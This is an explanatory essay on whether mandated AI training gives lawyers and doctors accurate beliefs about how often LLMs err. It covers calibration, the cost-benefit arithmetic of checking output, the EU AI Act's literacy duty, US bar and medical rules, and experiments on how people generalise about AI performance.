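# Can Mandated Training Give Professionals Accurate Mental Models of AI Capabilities?

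## What it means to know what an AI system can do

Lawyers, doctors and other professionals now use large language models (LLMs) to draft documents, summarise records and look things up. LLMs are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a request. They make mistakes, and the professional who signs the work is responsible for any in that work. Regulators, courts and employers have responded partly by mandating training, which the rules usually measure in hours or by a certificate of completion. Much of this training is part of continuing education, the courses that professionals take after qualifying to maintain their competence (CME in medicine, CLE in law).

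The legal basis for mandated training is often a competence duty, which requires professionals to have the knowledge their work calls for, including knowledge of their tools. Some rules refer instead to AI literacy, a term defined in the European Union's AI Act that means the skills and knowledge a person needs to use AI in an informed way. A verification duty, by contrast, requires professionals to check AI output before relying on it, whatever they believe about the system.

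Mandated training rests on the assumption that a course can teach people what a system does well and badly, and that they will then use it accordingly. Testing that assumption requires defining some terms and doing a little arithmetic.

### Mental models, calibration and discrimination

A person's mental model of an AI system is their set of beliefs about which tasks the system does well, which it does badly, and how often it errs on each. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this more precisely, starting from the system's error boundary, a function that marks each input as one the system gets right or wrong. The mental model is the user's own version of that function, and it marks the inputs on which they trust the system. Where the two disagree, the user either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Some disagreement may be unavoidable because people and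 machines have different information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips his tablets when the electronic record does not show it.

Most professional work requires a finer judgment than trust or distrust, so it helps to let users estimate the probability that each answer is right. These estimates depend on two skills. Calibration is the match between how often a person expects the system to be right and how often it is right. Discrimination is the ability to tell cases where the system is likely to be right from cases where it is likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both. Its calibration score is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of confidence ratings, with fuller bins given more weight, so zero is perfect. Its discrimination score, known as the AUC,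 is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the person was more confident in the correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A user's expectations can be well calibrated overall and still not help her tell which answers are likely to be wrong. In a made-up example, a law firm uses one system equally often for two tasks. It summarises documents correctly 95% of the time and answers questions about local court procedure correctly 65% of the time, for an average of 80%. A lawyer who expects 80% accuracy on both tasks has a calibration error of zero, but her discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance. In 100 answers of each kind, 5 summaries and 35 procedure answers are wrong. If she has time to check 100 of the 200 and picks them at random, she will look at about 20 wrong ones. A colleague who knows the accuracy on each task will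 check the procedure answers and look at 35 wrong ones.

Even the colleague has an AUC of only 0.73 (counting ties as half), because he knows nothing that would let him tell the 35 bad procedure answers from the 65 good ones. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had an AUC of about 0.59. Most of them lacked expertise in the subjects, and they judged answers from models that are now old.

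A course that gives one accuracy figure for a system can therefore teach calibration at best. Figures for each kind of case do seem to help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports user studies with 225 participants in three domains, in which descriptions of how a model performed on subgroups of cases helped people correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. Having the system flag its own doubtful answers is an incomplete substitute. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for the models themselves, noting that an LLM can estimate its average error rate well but have a poor sense of which answers are wrong.

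### When a check pays

Beliefs about a system matter through what people do with its output, and the basic choice is whether to check it. Write *p* for the probability that an answer is wrong, *L* for the cost of an error that gets through, and *c* for the cost of a check. Using the answer unchecked costs *p* × *L* on average. Checking costs *c* and, if the check always finds the error, nothing more. So checking pays when

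*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

(Redoing a faulty answer costs something too, but the user pays that whether the error surfaces at once or later, so it cancels out. *L* is the extra damage from finding the error late.)

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming derived the rule for incoming factory parts, and *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) sets out his examples. A television maker could test a circuit for $0.30, while a bad circuit in a finished set cost $30 to fix, so testing broke even at a defect rate of 1%. The actual rate was 0.015%, but the company tested every circuit and lost almost 30 cents on each, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them. In a department store, a check cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500, so checking broke even at an error rate of 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so it was cheaper to check them all.

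Suppose an error in a professional's work costs $5,000 and a check costs $50, so checking is worthwhile only if the system errs more than 1% of the time. A user who believes the error rate is 0.5% expects an unchecked answer to cost $25 on average and skips the check. If the true rate is 5%, an unchecked answer costs $250 on average, and skipping the check loses $200. Over 100 answers, about five errors get through and cost $25,000, when $5,000 of checking would have stopped them. The opposite mistake costs less per answer. A user who believes the rate is 5% when it is 0.1% spends $50 to avoid an average loss of $5, wasting $45. Over 1,000 answers, that user spends $50,000 to stop about one $5,000 error.

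The decision to check depends only on whether the error rate is above or below break-even. Someone who believes the rate is 5% when it is 40% has a very poor mental model but, with break-even at 1%, still correctly decides to check. The summaries (5% wrong) and the procedure answers (35% wrong) both need checking at these stakes for the same reason. The difference between them matters when break-even falls between the two rates. If an error costs $500 and a check costs $50, break-even is 10%, and a lawyer who expects 20% errors everywhere checks the summaries too, wasting an average of $25 on each. If a check costs $125, break-even is 25%, so she checks nothing and loses an average of $50 on each procedure answer. As a rough guide, a verification duty can stand in for knowledge where *c* / *L* is well below any plausible error rate, because a user then doesn't need a detailed mental model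 to decide whether to check.

This assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks find only half of the errors, the break-even error rate doubles to 2%, and at a true error rate of 5% a user who checks everything still loses an average of $125 per answer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes imperfect checking in a mathematical model of a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. In the model, the chance of catching an error depends on the worker's skill at checking and rises with effort at a diminishing rate. A worker who catches an error may still fail to correct it.

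Huang and colleagues' model also separates the worker's losses from the institution's. A worker who spends time on checks and bears only part of the damage from errors has a higher break-even point than the employer would like, and can rationally skip checks even with an accurate view of the system. Inaccurate beliefs also change what workers do. When the system's true success rate was set at 65% and the worker's belief at 70%, more workers delegated excessively; with a belief of 60%, more workers did the task by hand. These results come from a model and don't show how large the effects are in any real office.

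### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that one should have checked or rejected, and under-reliance means checking or rejecting output that one should have accepted. The user who believed the error rate was 0.5% over-relied, and the user who believed it was 5% when it was 0.1% under-relied.

Laboratory researchers usually define over-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, counts it as over-reliance when a person accepts advice that is wrong. That suits an experiment, in which the researchers already know the right answers, but a professional has to decide before anyone knows. A professional who follows the checking rule and accepts a kind of answer that fails once in a thousand times has still over-relied by this definition if that particular answer is wrong.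 The review also separates reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. People may have to rely on a system they distrust, so surveys of trust are a poor guide to how people use AI. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices, which limits what they can show about professionals.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits Mosier and colleagues with the term and with dividing it into omission errors, where a person misses what the machine failed to flag, and commission errors, where a person gives up a correct judgement for the machine's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes how researchers can count commission errors directly. They record a person's judgement, show the person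 the system's output, and count the correct judgements that the person changed to follow wrong advice.

A professional with an accurate mental model of an AI system may still rely on it too much. A pathologist may know the system's error rate and still defer to it on the slide in front of her. It is also uncertain whether people check more carefully when the stakes are higher, as the checking rule requires. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh costs against benefits and engage more with a task when checking is easy or the reward is larger. However, in an experiment reported in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose took longer over their decisions and tended to defer more to the system when it was wrong. The increase in deference was only a trend, and it comes from one experiment.

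### Why LLMs are hard to model

Deming's rule assumes that *p* is stable. Papadakis, who compared the rule with manufacturing cases in 1985, called it a critical assumption that the factory monitors its process continuously and that no batch comes from a period when the process was out of control. Even a plant that has stopped routine inspection keeps sampling to check that the process hasn't changed. A lawyer using an LLM has no such monitoring, and LLMs have several properties that make *p* hard to learn from experience.

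AI systems perform unevenly on tasks that look alike. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn an error boundary more easily when a few features describe it and those features cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones. Even then, one participant, whose simulated system failed on every small circle, needed about 45 rounds to learn this, with feedback after each. LLMs have no error boundary this simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their performance as "jagged" and reports that systems that excel at complex tasks still invent citations and facts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures on questions built from templates were concentrated in a small subset of the values filled in, so two versions of what looks like one question can have very different error rates.

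In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The average accuracy of GPT-5.5, the steadiest model they tested without step-by-step reasoning, changed by less than one percentage point on each of four benchmarks. Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, rising on some and falling on others. On the worst-hit tenth of questions, GPT-5.5 lost up to 12 points and Mistral Large 3 lost up to 53. Giving models more computing time when answering reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The affected questions also differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on two of the benchmarks, so a user who knows where one model fails can infer little about where another will.

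People tend to infer one ability from another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the hypothetical case of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, a task a user would very likely give it.

AI systems also write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them any better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Fluency also keeps *c* high, because readers can't judge an answer by how well it is written and have to check its content. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of generating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which pushes organisations towards using unverified output. Developers also replace their models every few months,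 so a mental model built through use may describe a system that has since been replaced.

### From attendance to result

For mandated training to protect a client or patient, a professional has to attend the course and learn something that makes their beliefs about the AI system more accurate. Those beliefs then have to change what the professional does at work in a way that leaves the client or patient better off. Studies of training measure different steps in this sequence.

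| Link | What a study at this link records |
| --- | --- |
| Attendance | Hours logged, certificates issued |
| Knowledge | Test scores before and after the course |
| Belief about the system | Estimates of how often it is right on each kind of task, set against its measured accuracy |
| Behaviour at work | How often people check output, and which output they check |
| Result for the client or patient | Errors that reach the client, health outcomes |

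Medical educators have long used a similar ladder. Moore, Green and Gallis's *Achieving Desired Results and Improved Outcomes* (2009) sets out seven levels, from participation and satisfaction, through learning, competence and performance, to the health of patients and populations. It has no separate level for beliefs about how reliable a tool is, and for AI those beliefs need their own level. A lawyer can correctly answer in a quiz that LLMs sometimes invent cases and still believe that hers does so one time in 200. If checking is worthwhile only when the rate is above 1%, she will not check.

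Most studies of training don't follow its effects into professional practice. The review *Use of Digital Technology for Developing Communication Skills* (2026) covered 121 studies of training for medical students and doctors. Of these, 114 measured outcomes in an educational setting, six looked at behaviour in clinical practice, and one looked at patients.

Whether success at one link carries to the next is partly an empirical question, and the general evidence on workplace training is mixed. In *Effectiveness of training in organizations*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues pooled studies of many kinds of training and found average effects of 0.60 to 0.63 standard deviations on trainees' reactions, learning, behaviour and results. These similar averages do not show that gains pass intact from one link to the next, because they rest on different sets of data, with 234 effect estimates for learning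 and only 26 for results. Grossman et al. (2011) report that in the same meta-analysis, effects shrank substantially when learning measures were compared with later behaviour at work.

Test scores also seem to be a weak predictor. *A Meta-Analysis on the Relations Among Training Criteria* found that trainees' ratings of how useful a course had been correlated more strongly with their later use of it on the job than tests of what they had learned did. So training at work does often change behaviour, but a good mark at the end of a course is weak evidence that it has done so in a given case.

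The later links can fail too. People who check more may check badly, so that no fewer errors reach the client. A trial that finds no change in patients' health does not by itself show which link failed. Attendance is the easiest link to record. *The Educational Impact of Web-Based, Faculty-Led Continuing Medical Education Programs* reports that for many years it was all health professionals had to document for certification or to renew a licence. The American accreditor of continuing medical education now asks course providers to demonstrate changes in competence, performance or patient outcomes.

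## What professional rules require people to learn about AI

Some AI training rules require little more than attendance. Others require people to have a certain amount of knowledge, and a growing number require them to check the system's output. These requirements differ in whether anyone would notice that a lawyer or doctor believes something false about the system she uses. Readers can determine much of this from the text of the rules, which specifies who must do what and what counts as proof.

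### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act applies across professions. It covers providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use AI systems in their work. Deployers include hospitals and solo lawyers with chatbot subscriptions. The article took effect on 2 February 2025, and the EU rewrote it in July 2026.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the original and amended rules on AI literacy. The original required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and anyone else operating AI systems on their behalf. The version in force since 27 July 2026 requires them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but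 they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Both versions require organisations to consider what these people already know, where they will use the system, and whom they will use it on.

AI literacy is still defined as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and become aware of AI's opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. This is looser than a mental model in the sense used so far, because it does not mention which tasks a system gets wrong or how often. A nurse who knows that a transcription tool can invent sentences is aware of a risk, even if she thinks this happens once a year when it happens daily. It seems fair to read "informed" as requiring people to know roughly how well a tool works, but the official guidance does not state this explicitly.

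The European Commission published *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, in 2025, when the original wording of Article 4 of the EU AI Act still applied. The Commission said staff should at least understand what AI is, how it works, which systems their organisation uses, and what the opportunities and dangers are. It warned that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, and said people who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should be told about specific risks such as hallucination (the invention of false content). But it also said that Article 4 does not require organisations to measure what employees know, and that they need no certificate and can keep an internal record of their training. According to the Commission, people with a degree or experience in AI development would normally count as literate without further action, depending on the tool.

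*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (interface, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Commission specified what a "sufficient level" of AI literacy would be, which left organisations to work out for themselves what to do. National market surveillance authorities, which police the Act in each member state, were to begin supervising Article 4 on 2 August 2026. The EU replaced the original wording six days before that date, so enforcement never clarified what it required.

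### Why the EU softened it

The Commission had wanted to go further. In November 2025 it proposed to remove the duty from providers and deployers and have the Commission and the member states promote AI literacy instead. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, the Commission estimated that this would save businesses €222.75 million, just over half of the €429.5 million a year it expected from all its changes to the Act. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

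The Council, which represents the member states' governments, also preferred encouragement to obligation. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament's negotiators restored the duty but lowered the standard. The final text is close to their version. Recital 8 of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the official reasons. Stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The recital also says that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions.

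Opponents of the Commission's plan argued mainly about who should be responsible. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted to keep the duty on organisations, and said any new task for governments should complement the responsibilities of those who build and use the systems, not replace them (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The Standing Committee of European Doctors also asked the EU to keep the "sufficient level", and the consumer organisation BEUC objected to reversing the obligation. Telecoms trade groups supported the Commission.

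This dispute was about cost and responsibility. Recital 8 cites the burden of literacy measures, but neither it nor the data protection bodies' published summary of their opinion contains evidence on whether those measures had made anyone better informed.

How much the change matters is less clear than either side implied. The original text already asked only for measures taken to an organisation's "best extent", and the Commission had already said that nobody had to measure the result. *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026), a guide for freelancers, still repeats the view that a duty to reach a result became a duty to use certain means. The change did remove a standard under which an authority could have asked, after something went wrong, whether the people involved had known enough. Under the new text it can ask whether their employer took supportive measures. Clemens, who runs a platform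 for freelancers and is not a regulator, reckons that a one-person business needs only a one-page note on AI use and a dated list of things read, watched or tested. In his view, someone who can explain why a language model invents sources already knows more than enough, though that person may still have no idea how often the model does it.

### The stricter duty for high-risk systems

The AI Act requires more of people who oversee high-risk systems. This legal category covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Cabral (2025) reads this as requiring deeper and more specialised knowledge of the particular system than Article 4 expects of staff in general. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be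 designed so that their overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limitations and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 26(2) is the part of the EU AI Act closest to requiring an accurate mental model, but it does not apply yet. The July 2026 law kept the requirement (Lewis Silkin, 2026) but postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The article also sets no test of competence, so a hospital could decide that a radiologist is competent to oversee a system without asking her how often she expects it to miss a tumour.

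### What American lawyers have to know

In the United States, individual states regulate lawyers. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, writes Model Rules that states adopt, often with changes. Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, and since 2012 its Comment 8 has stated that lawyers should keep up with developments in their field, including "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Comments guide the interpretation of a rule but add no obligations. Comment 8 does not specify which technologies lawyers should understand, how well they should understand them, or how they can show compliance.

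The ABA explained what this means for LLMs in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Lawyers need not become experts, but they must have "a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the specific tool they might use. They can get it by studying the tool themselves or drawing on others' expertise, and they must keep it up to date. The opinion is advisory, but it comes closer than the other guidance for lawyers discussed here to calling for a mental model of a particular system.

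In the ABA's view, that knowledge also affects how much a lawyer must check, which depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses an AI tool to summarise many long contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts herself, and found the summaries accurate, she would not necessarily have to read all the rest.

This is sensible advice, but the opinion gives no sample size. Suppose she tests 30 summaries and finds no errors. A tool that errs on 9.5% of summaries would still pass that test about one time in 20, so she could not rule out an error rate of nearly 10% with the usual 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1%, which was the break-even point for a $50 check against a $5,000 error, she would need about 300 summaries without an error. A lawyer who stops checking after 30 may follow the ABA's example faithfully and still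 have a mistaken belief about the tool's accuracy. The contracts in her sample also have to resemble the ones she will later leave unread.

The New York State Bar Association, another voluntary body, has since adopted longer guidance, *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October 2026. The 96-page document contains 20 guidelines, with separate ones for competence in using AI tools, the reliability of the tools, verifying AI-assisted work, and AI systems with authority to act on their own. The commentary on competence is the longest, at about 19 pages. The association also recommends periodic updates. The courts, rather than the association, license and discipline New York's lawyers, so the guidelines serve as advice on how to read binding rules.

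### California's move towards checking

California has taken two routes to changing its rules on AI. The first is through the State Bar, the public agency that licenses the state's lawyers. In March 2026, its ethics committee approved proposed amendments to the comments on six rules of professional conduct. Butler (2026), in *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice*, reports that the new comment on competence would explicitly include artificial intelligence in lawyers' duty to keep up with changes. A comment on supervision would require lawyers to review and independently verify any AI output they use in representing a client.

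Butler prematurely treats the duty to keep up with AI as already binding, because amendments of this kind take effect only once the California Supreme Court approves them. The Daily Journal's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026) notes that these amendments revise only the comments, not the rules themselves.

The State Bar of California's *COPRAC Advisory Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hallucinations* (2026), which interprets existing rules, advises that competent use of AI requires understanding its limitations, including invented content and outdated or incomplete legal authorities. Lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of their work even if they didn't know that AI tools invent things, and they must independently verify AI-assisted work before relying on it in any context. Supervising lawyers must also put reasonable policies, training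 and oversight in place.

The second route was legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027 (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). The bill grew out of what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) described as a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges had carelessly relied on faulty AI output.

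The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Lawyers who use it as an aid must keep confidential information out of systems that do not restrict access to it, and must tell the court when they use it for a document they submit. They must also take reasonable steps to verify that the output is accurate and correct any errors, but these duties do not include taking a course or passing a test.

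The statute treats citations more strictly than other output. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, whose analysis Carolino quotes, note that this includes citations supplied by a paralegal or copied from an old brief. They suggest that reasonable verification may mean confirming that the authority exists, remains good law and supports the point. The citation rule is in the part of the code on signing court papers, so a judge can impose sanctions for a breach. In most cases the lawyer first has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. That part of the code does not apply to discovery requests and responses, which the two sides exchange before trial.

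### New Jersey's one credit

New Jersey lawyers must complete 24 hours of continuing legal education every two years. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Notice to the Bar* (2026) announced that at least one of those hours must now be in "technology-related subjects". The requirement first applies to lawyers whose cycle ends on 31 December 2027, who will report on it in early 2028.

One hour in 24 is about 4% of the total, or half an hour a year, and AI is only one of the topics that can fill it. The court's definition begins with developments in AI, including generative AI, and goes on to legal software, gathering and authenticating electronic evidence, cybersecurity, privacy, data breaches, electronic legal research, preparing court documents, and overseeing outside vendors. The list is open-ended. A lawyer can meet the requirement with an hour on authenticating text messages and learn nothing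 about LLMs.

She then certifies her own compliance and keeps the required records. The rule does not include an exam on the subject, so her records would look the same whatever she had learned. This approach also applies to New Jersey's other 23 hours, so the court is not being more lenient about AI.

Two New Jersey lawyers could attend the same one-hour AI class and use the same research tool, which invents 5% of its citations. One might learn the correct rate and check her citations, while the other might come away thinking the rate is 0.5%, below the 1% break-even for checking, and not check. Both would certify the same hour, so the court would know that both attended a class but not which one was about to file an unchecked brief.

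### Doctors

Medical regulators have relied mostly on general duties that predate LLMs. In the UK, the General Medical Council licenses doctors and sets their standards in *Good Medical Practice* (2024). Doctors must work within the limits of their competence and keep their knowledge and skills up to date. They discuss their learning at a yearly appraisal, and the council normally renews their licences every five years, based partly on these appraisals. The council sets no minimum number of training hours, and its standards don't require a course on AI. An appraisal could cover a doctor's beliefs about a diagnostic tool, but only if the doctor or the appraiser raised them.

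In the US, state boards license doctors, and most require a certain number of hours of continuing medical education. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose guidance does not bind the boards, adopted guidance on AI in 2024. It encourages doctors to learn about the tools and holds them responsible for how they use them. It also advises doctors to be ready to explain why they followed an AI system's recommendation, and to document their reasons when they depart from one. A reviewer can examine a doctor's reason for a decision about one patient more easily than her general understanding of a system. But a doctor with a good reason to trust the system for that patient may still have a poor idea of how often it errs on others.

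Texas went further with Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. Health practitioners may use AI for diagnosis if they review every record the AI creates to the standard the Texas Medical Board sets for medical records. They must also tell patients they are using AI. As in California's new law, the duty applies to the AI's output.

### Which duties could expose a wrong belief

The table sorts these rules by what they ask for.

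| Duty | Examples | Usual proof | What could reveal a wrong belief about a system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attend training | New Jersey's technology credit | The professional's own certification | Nothing in the record |
| Hold knowledge | AI Act, Articles 4 and 26(2); ABA Model Rule 1.1 and Opinion 512; *Good Medical Practice* | Training records, an appraisal, or nothing until a complaint | Comparing the person's estimates with the system's measured accuracy, which none of these rules requires |
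| Verify output | California's SB 574; Texas's SB 1188 | The professional's word, or the finished work | Errors found while checking, if someone counts them |

Some rules combine these duties. Under Opinion 512, lawyers should both understand a tool and verify its output, and supervising lawyers in California must provide training as well as checks.

A duty to know about AI rightly concerns what professionals believe, but nobody checks those beliefs. A firm could easily check them by giving its lawyers 50 outputs from the system they use, asking how likely each is to be correct, and comparing their answers with the truth. This would measure both calibration and discrimination, though only roughly with 50 outputs. Both the original Article 4 and the new version leave room for such a test, because the Commission's position was only that the law does not require measurement.

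Verification duties can expose a wrong belief as a side effect. Suppose a lawyer thinks her research tool is wrong one time in 200, when the true rate is one in 20. If she checks 100 answers, she will find about five errors. If her estimate were right, the chance of finding five or more would be roughly one in 6,000, so she has strong grounds to change her mind. An hour in a classroom is unlikely to give her such strong evidence about how her tool performs on her own work. But neither SB 574 nor SB 1188 requires her to count the errors, and a lawyer who corrects them one at a time over several months may never notice the total.

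Regulators usually learn that a professional missed a check only when an opponent, a judge or a patient finds an error, and the error does not show what the professional believed. A lawyer who filed a false citation may have thought that her tool never invents cases, or she may have known that it does and skipped the check to save time. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers rationally skip checks when they bear only part of the damage. More education might help a lawyer who misunderstood the tool but would probably do little for one who knew the risk.

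Professionals can rely too little on AI without breaking any of these rules. A doctor who distrusts a good system and redoes all its work makes her patients wait longer, but she complies fully because she has attended her courses, can describe the risks and has verified everything.

Duties to verify AI output depend less on a professional's beliefs about the tool than duties to understand AI do, but most still depend on them somewhat. Under California's citation rule, a lawyer has to check every citation, however reliable she thinks the tool is. For everything else in a document, such as a summary of the evidence or a statement of what a contract provides, the standard in SB 574 is "reasonable steps". Under Opinion 512, lawyers decide what is reasonable based on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wrongly believes that her tool summarises depositions almost perfectly will skim its summaries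 and consider that reasonable. She can do this in good faith, and the mistake may go unnoticed, because a summary that leaves out an important admission looks much like one that includes it.

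## Experiments on how people judge what an AI can do

A lawyer may believe that her tool summarises depositions almost perfectly because she has seen it summarise a few contracts well. Experiments are a good way to study how such beliefs form, because researchers know which answers the system got right and can control which ones each participant sees. They are a weaker guide to professionals like her, since most participants were members of the public or students who spent a short session on questions unrelated to their work.

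### From one answer to the next

Vafa and colleagues defined this process formally as a "human generalization function", written *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*). It is a person's estimate, after seeing how model *f* answered question *x′*, of the chance that *f* will answer question *x* correctly. For example, someone might put the chance at 60% for one tax question, then lower it to 45% after seeing the model get another tax question wrong.

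They measured these movements with a survey on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. Each did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the median session took 12 minutes. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard sets of LLM test questions, covering school and university subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. The survey collected about 19,000 judgements.

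For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed respondents more of those. On new pairs, BERT separated those that changed beliefs from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simple rule based only on whether the LLM had got the previous question right. So people generalise in a regular way that depends on what the questions are about. They also react more to failure. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change in belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

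According to MIT's news article *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), research participants were good at judging whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but much worse at judging this for LLMs.

Generalising in this way can make a more capable model less useful. If users know that a model can do only arithmetic, they will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. The hypothetical model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus will be wrong a third of the time if users trust it with equal amounts of all three.

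Vafa and colleagues scored eight LLMs on how well people's beliefs about each model would match its answers. The score is higher when people are confident in right answers and doubt wrong ones, and a weight sets how much the wrong ones matter. Each weight corresponds to a user who relies on the model only above a certain level of confidence. For a user who needs to be 50% sure, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the small model Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can induce false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

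That reversal is an early and fragile result. The gap of 0.013 comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and uses BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. The models are also old. In one example, Llama 2 worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at single-digit arithmetic, which is no longer a typical failure for a leading model. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026, so the ranking of models is weak evidence about current ones. The finding about people is more likely to hold, since it doesn't depend on which model they are judging, but that needs testing too. Respondents saw one answer per judgement, and habits may have changed now that many people use LLMs every day.

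### Assuming that hard for people means hard for AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) proposed that people make these generalisations through what they call human projection, the assumption that what is hard for humans is hard for AI.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The adults got 67% right on average. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82% right, and its success rate was about the same whether people found the problems easy or hard.

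They then asked 911 people to solve ten of the problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved them, with a small payment for accuracy. The estimates fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and theirs fell about twice as steeply. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual success rate of 82%, but participants overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

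The next part measured how one observation changed beliefs. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw it pass or fail a different problem, and estimated again. A success raised their estimate more when the problem they had seen was hard for humans, and a failure lowered it more when that problem was easy. By the study's regression estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised it about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, and a failure on one of the easiest lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

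Projection can also discourage people from using a good system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The mistakes were equally useless as answers, but some were stranger than others. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a person might mistakenly explain where to install one but would not recommend a brand of baby food. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost more confidence in the chatbot, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of the others. 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3% of the others, though that is a difference of about nine people. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so a strange mistake was a poor reason to avoid it.

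### One belief update, step by step

In a made-up example of projection, a lawyer tries out a research tool that she thinks is equally likely to be strong or weak. She expects a strong tool to get 98% of the questions she finds easy and 80% of those she finds hard right, and a weak tool to get 80% and 30%.

1. Before she sees any answers, her estimate for a hard question is halfway between 80% and 30%, which is 55%.
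2. The tool gets an easy question wrong. She expects this 2% of the time from a strong tool and 20% of the time from a weak one, so the failure is ten times likelier if the tool is weak.
3. She started with even odds, so the odds are now ten to one that the tool is weak. The chance that it is strong is 1 in 11, or about 9%.
4. Her new estimate for a hard question is 9% of 80 plus 91% of 30, or about 35%.

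One mistake on an easy question has lowered her estimate by 20 points. If the tool had failed a hard question instead, the odds that it was weak would have been 7 to 2, and her estimate would have dropped only to 41%.

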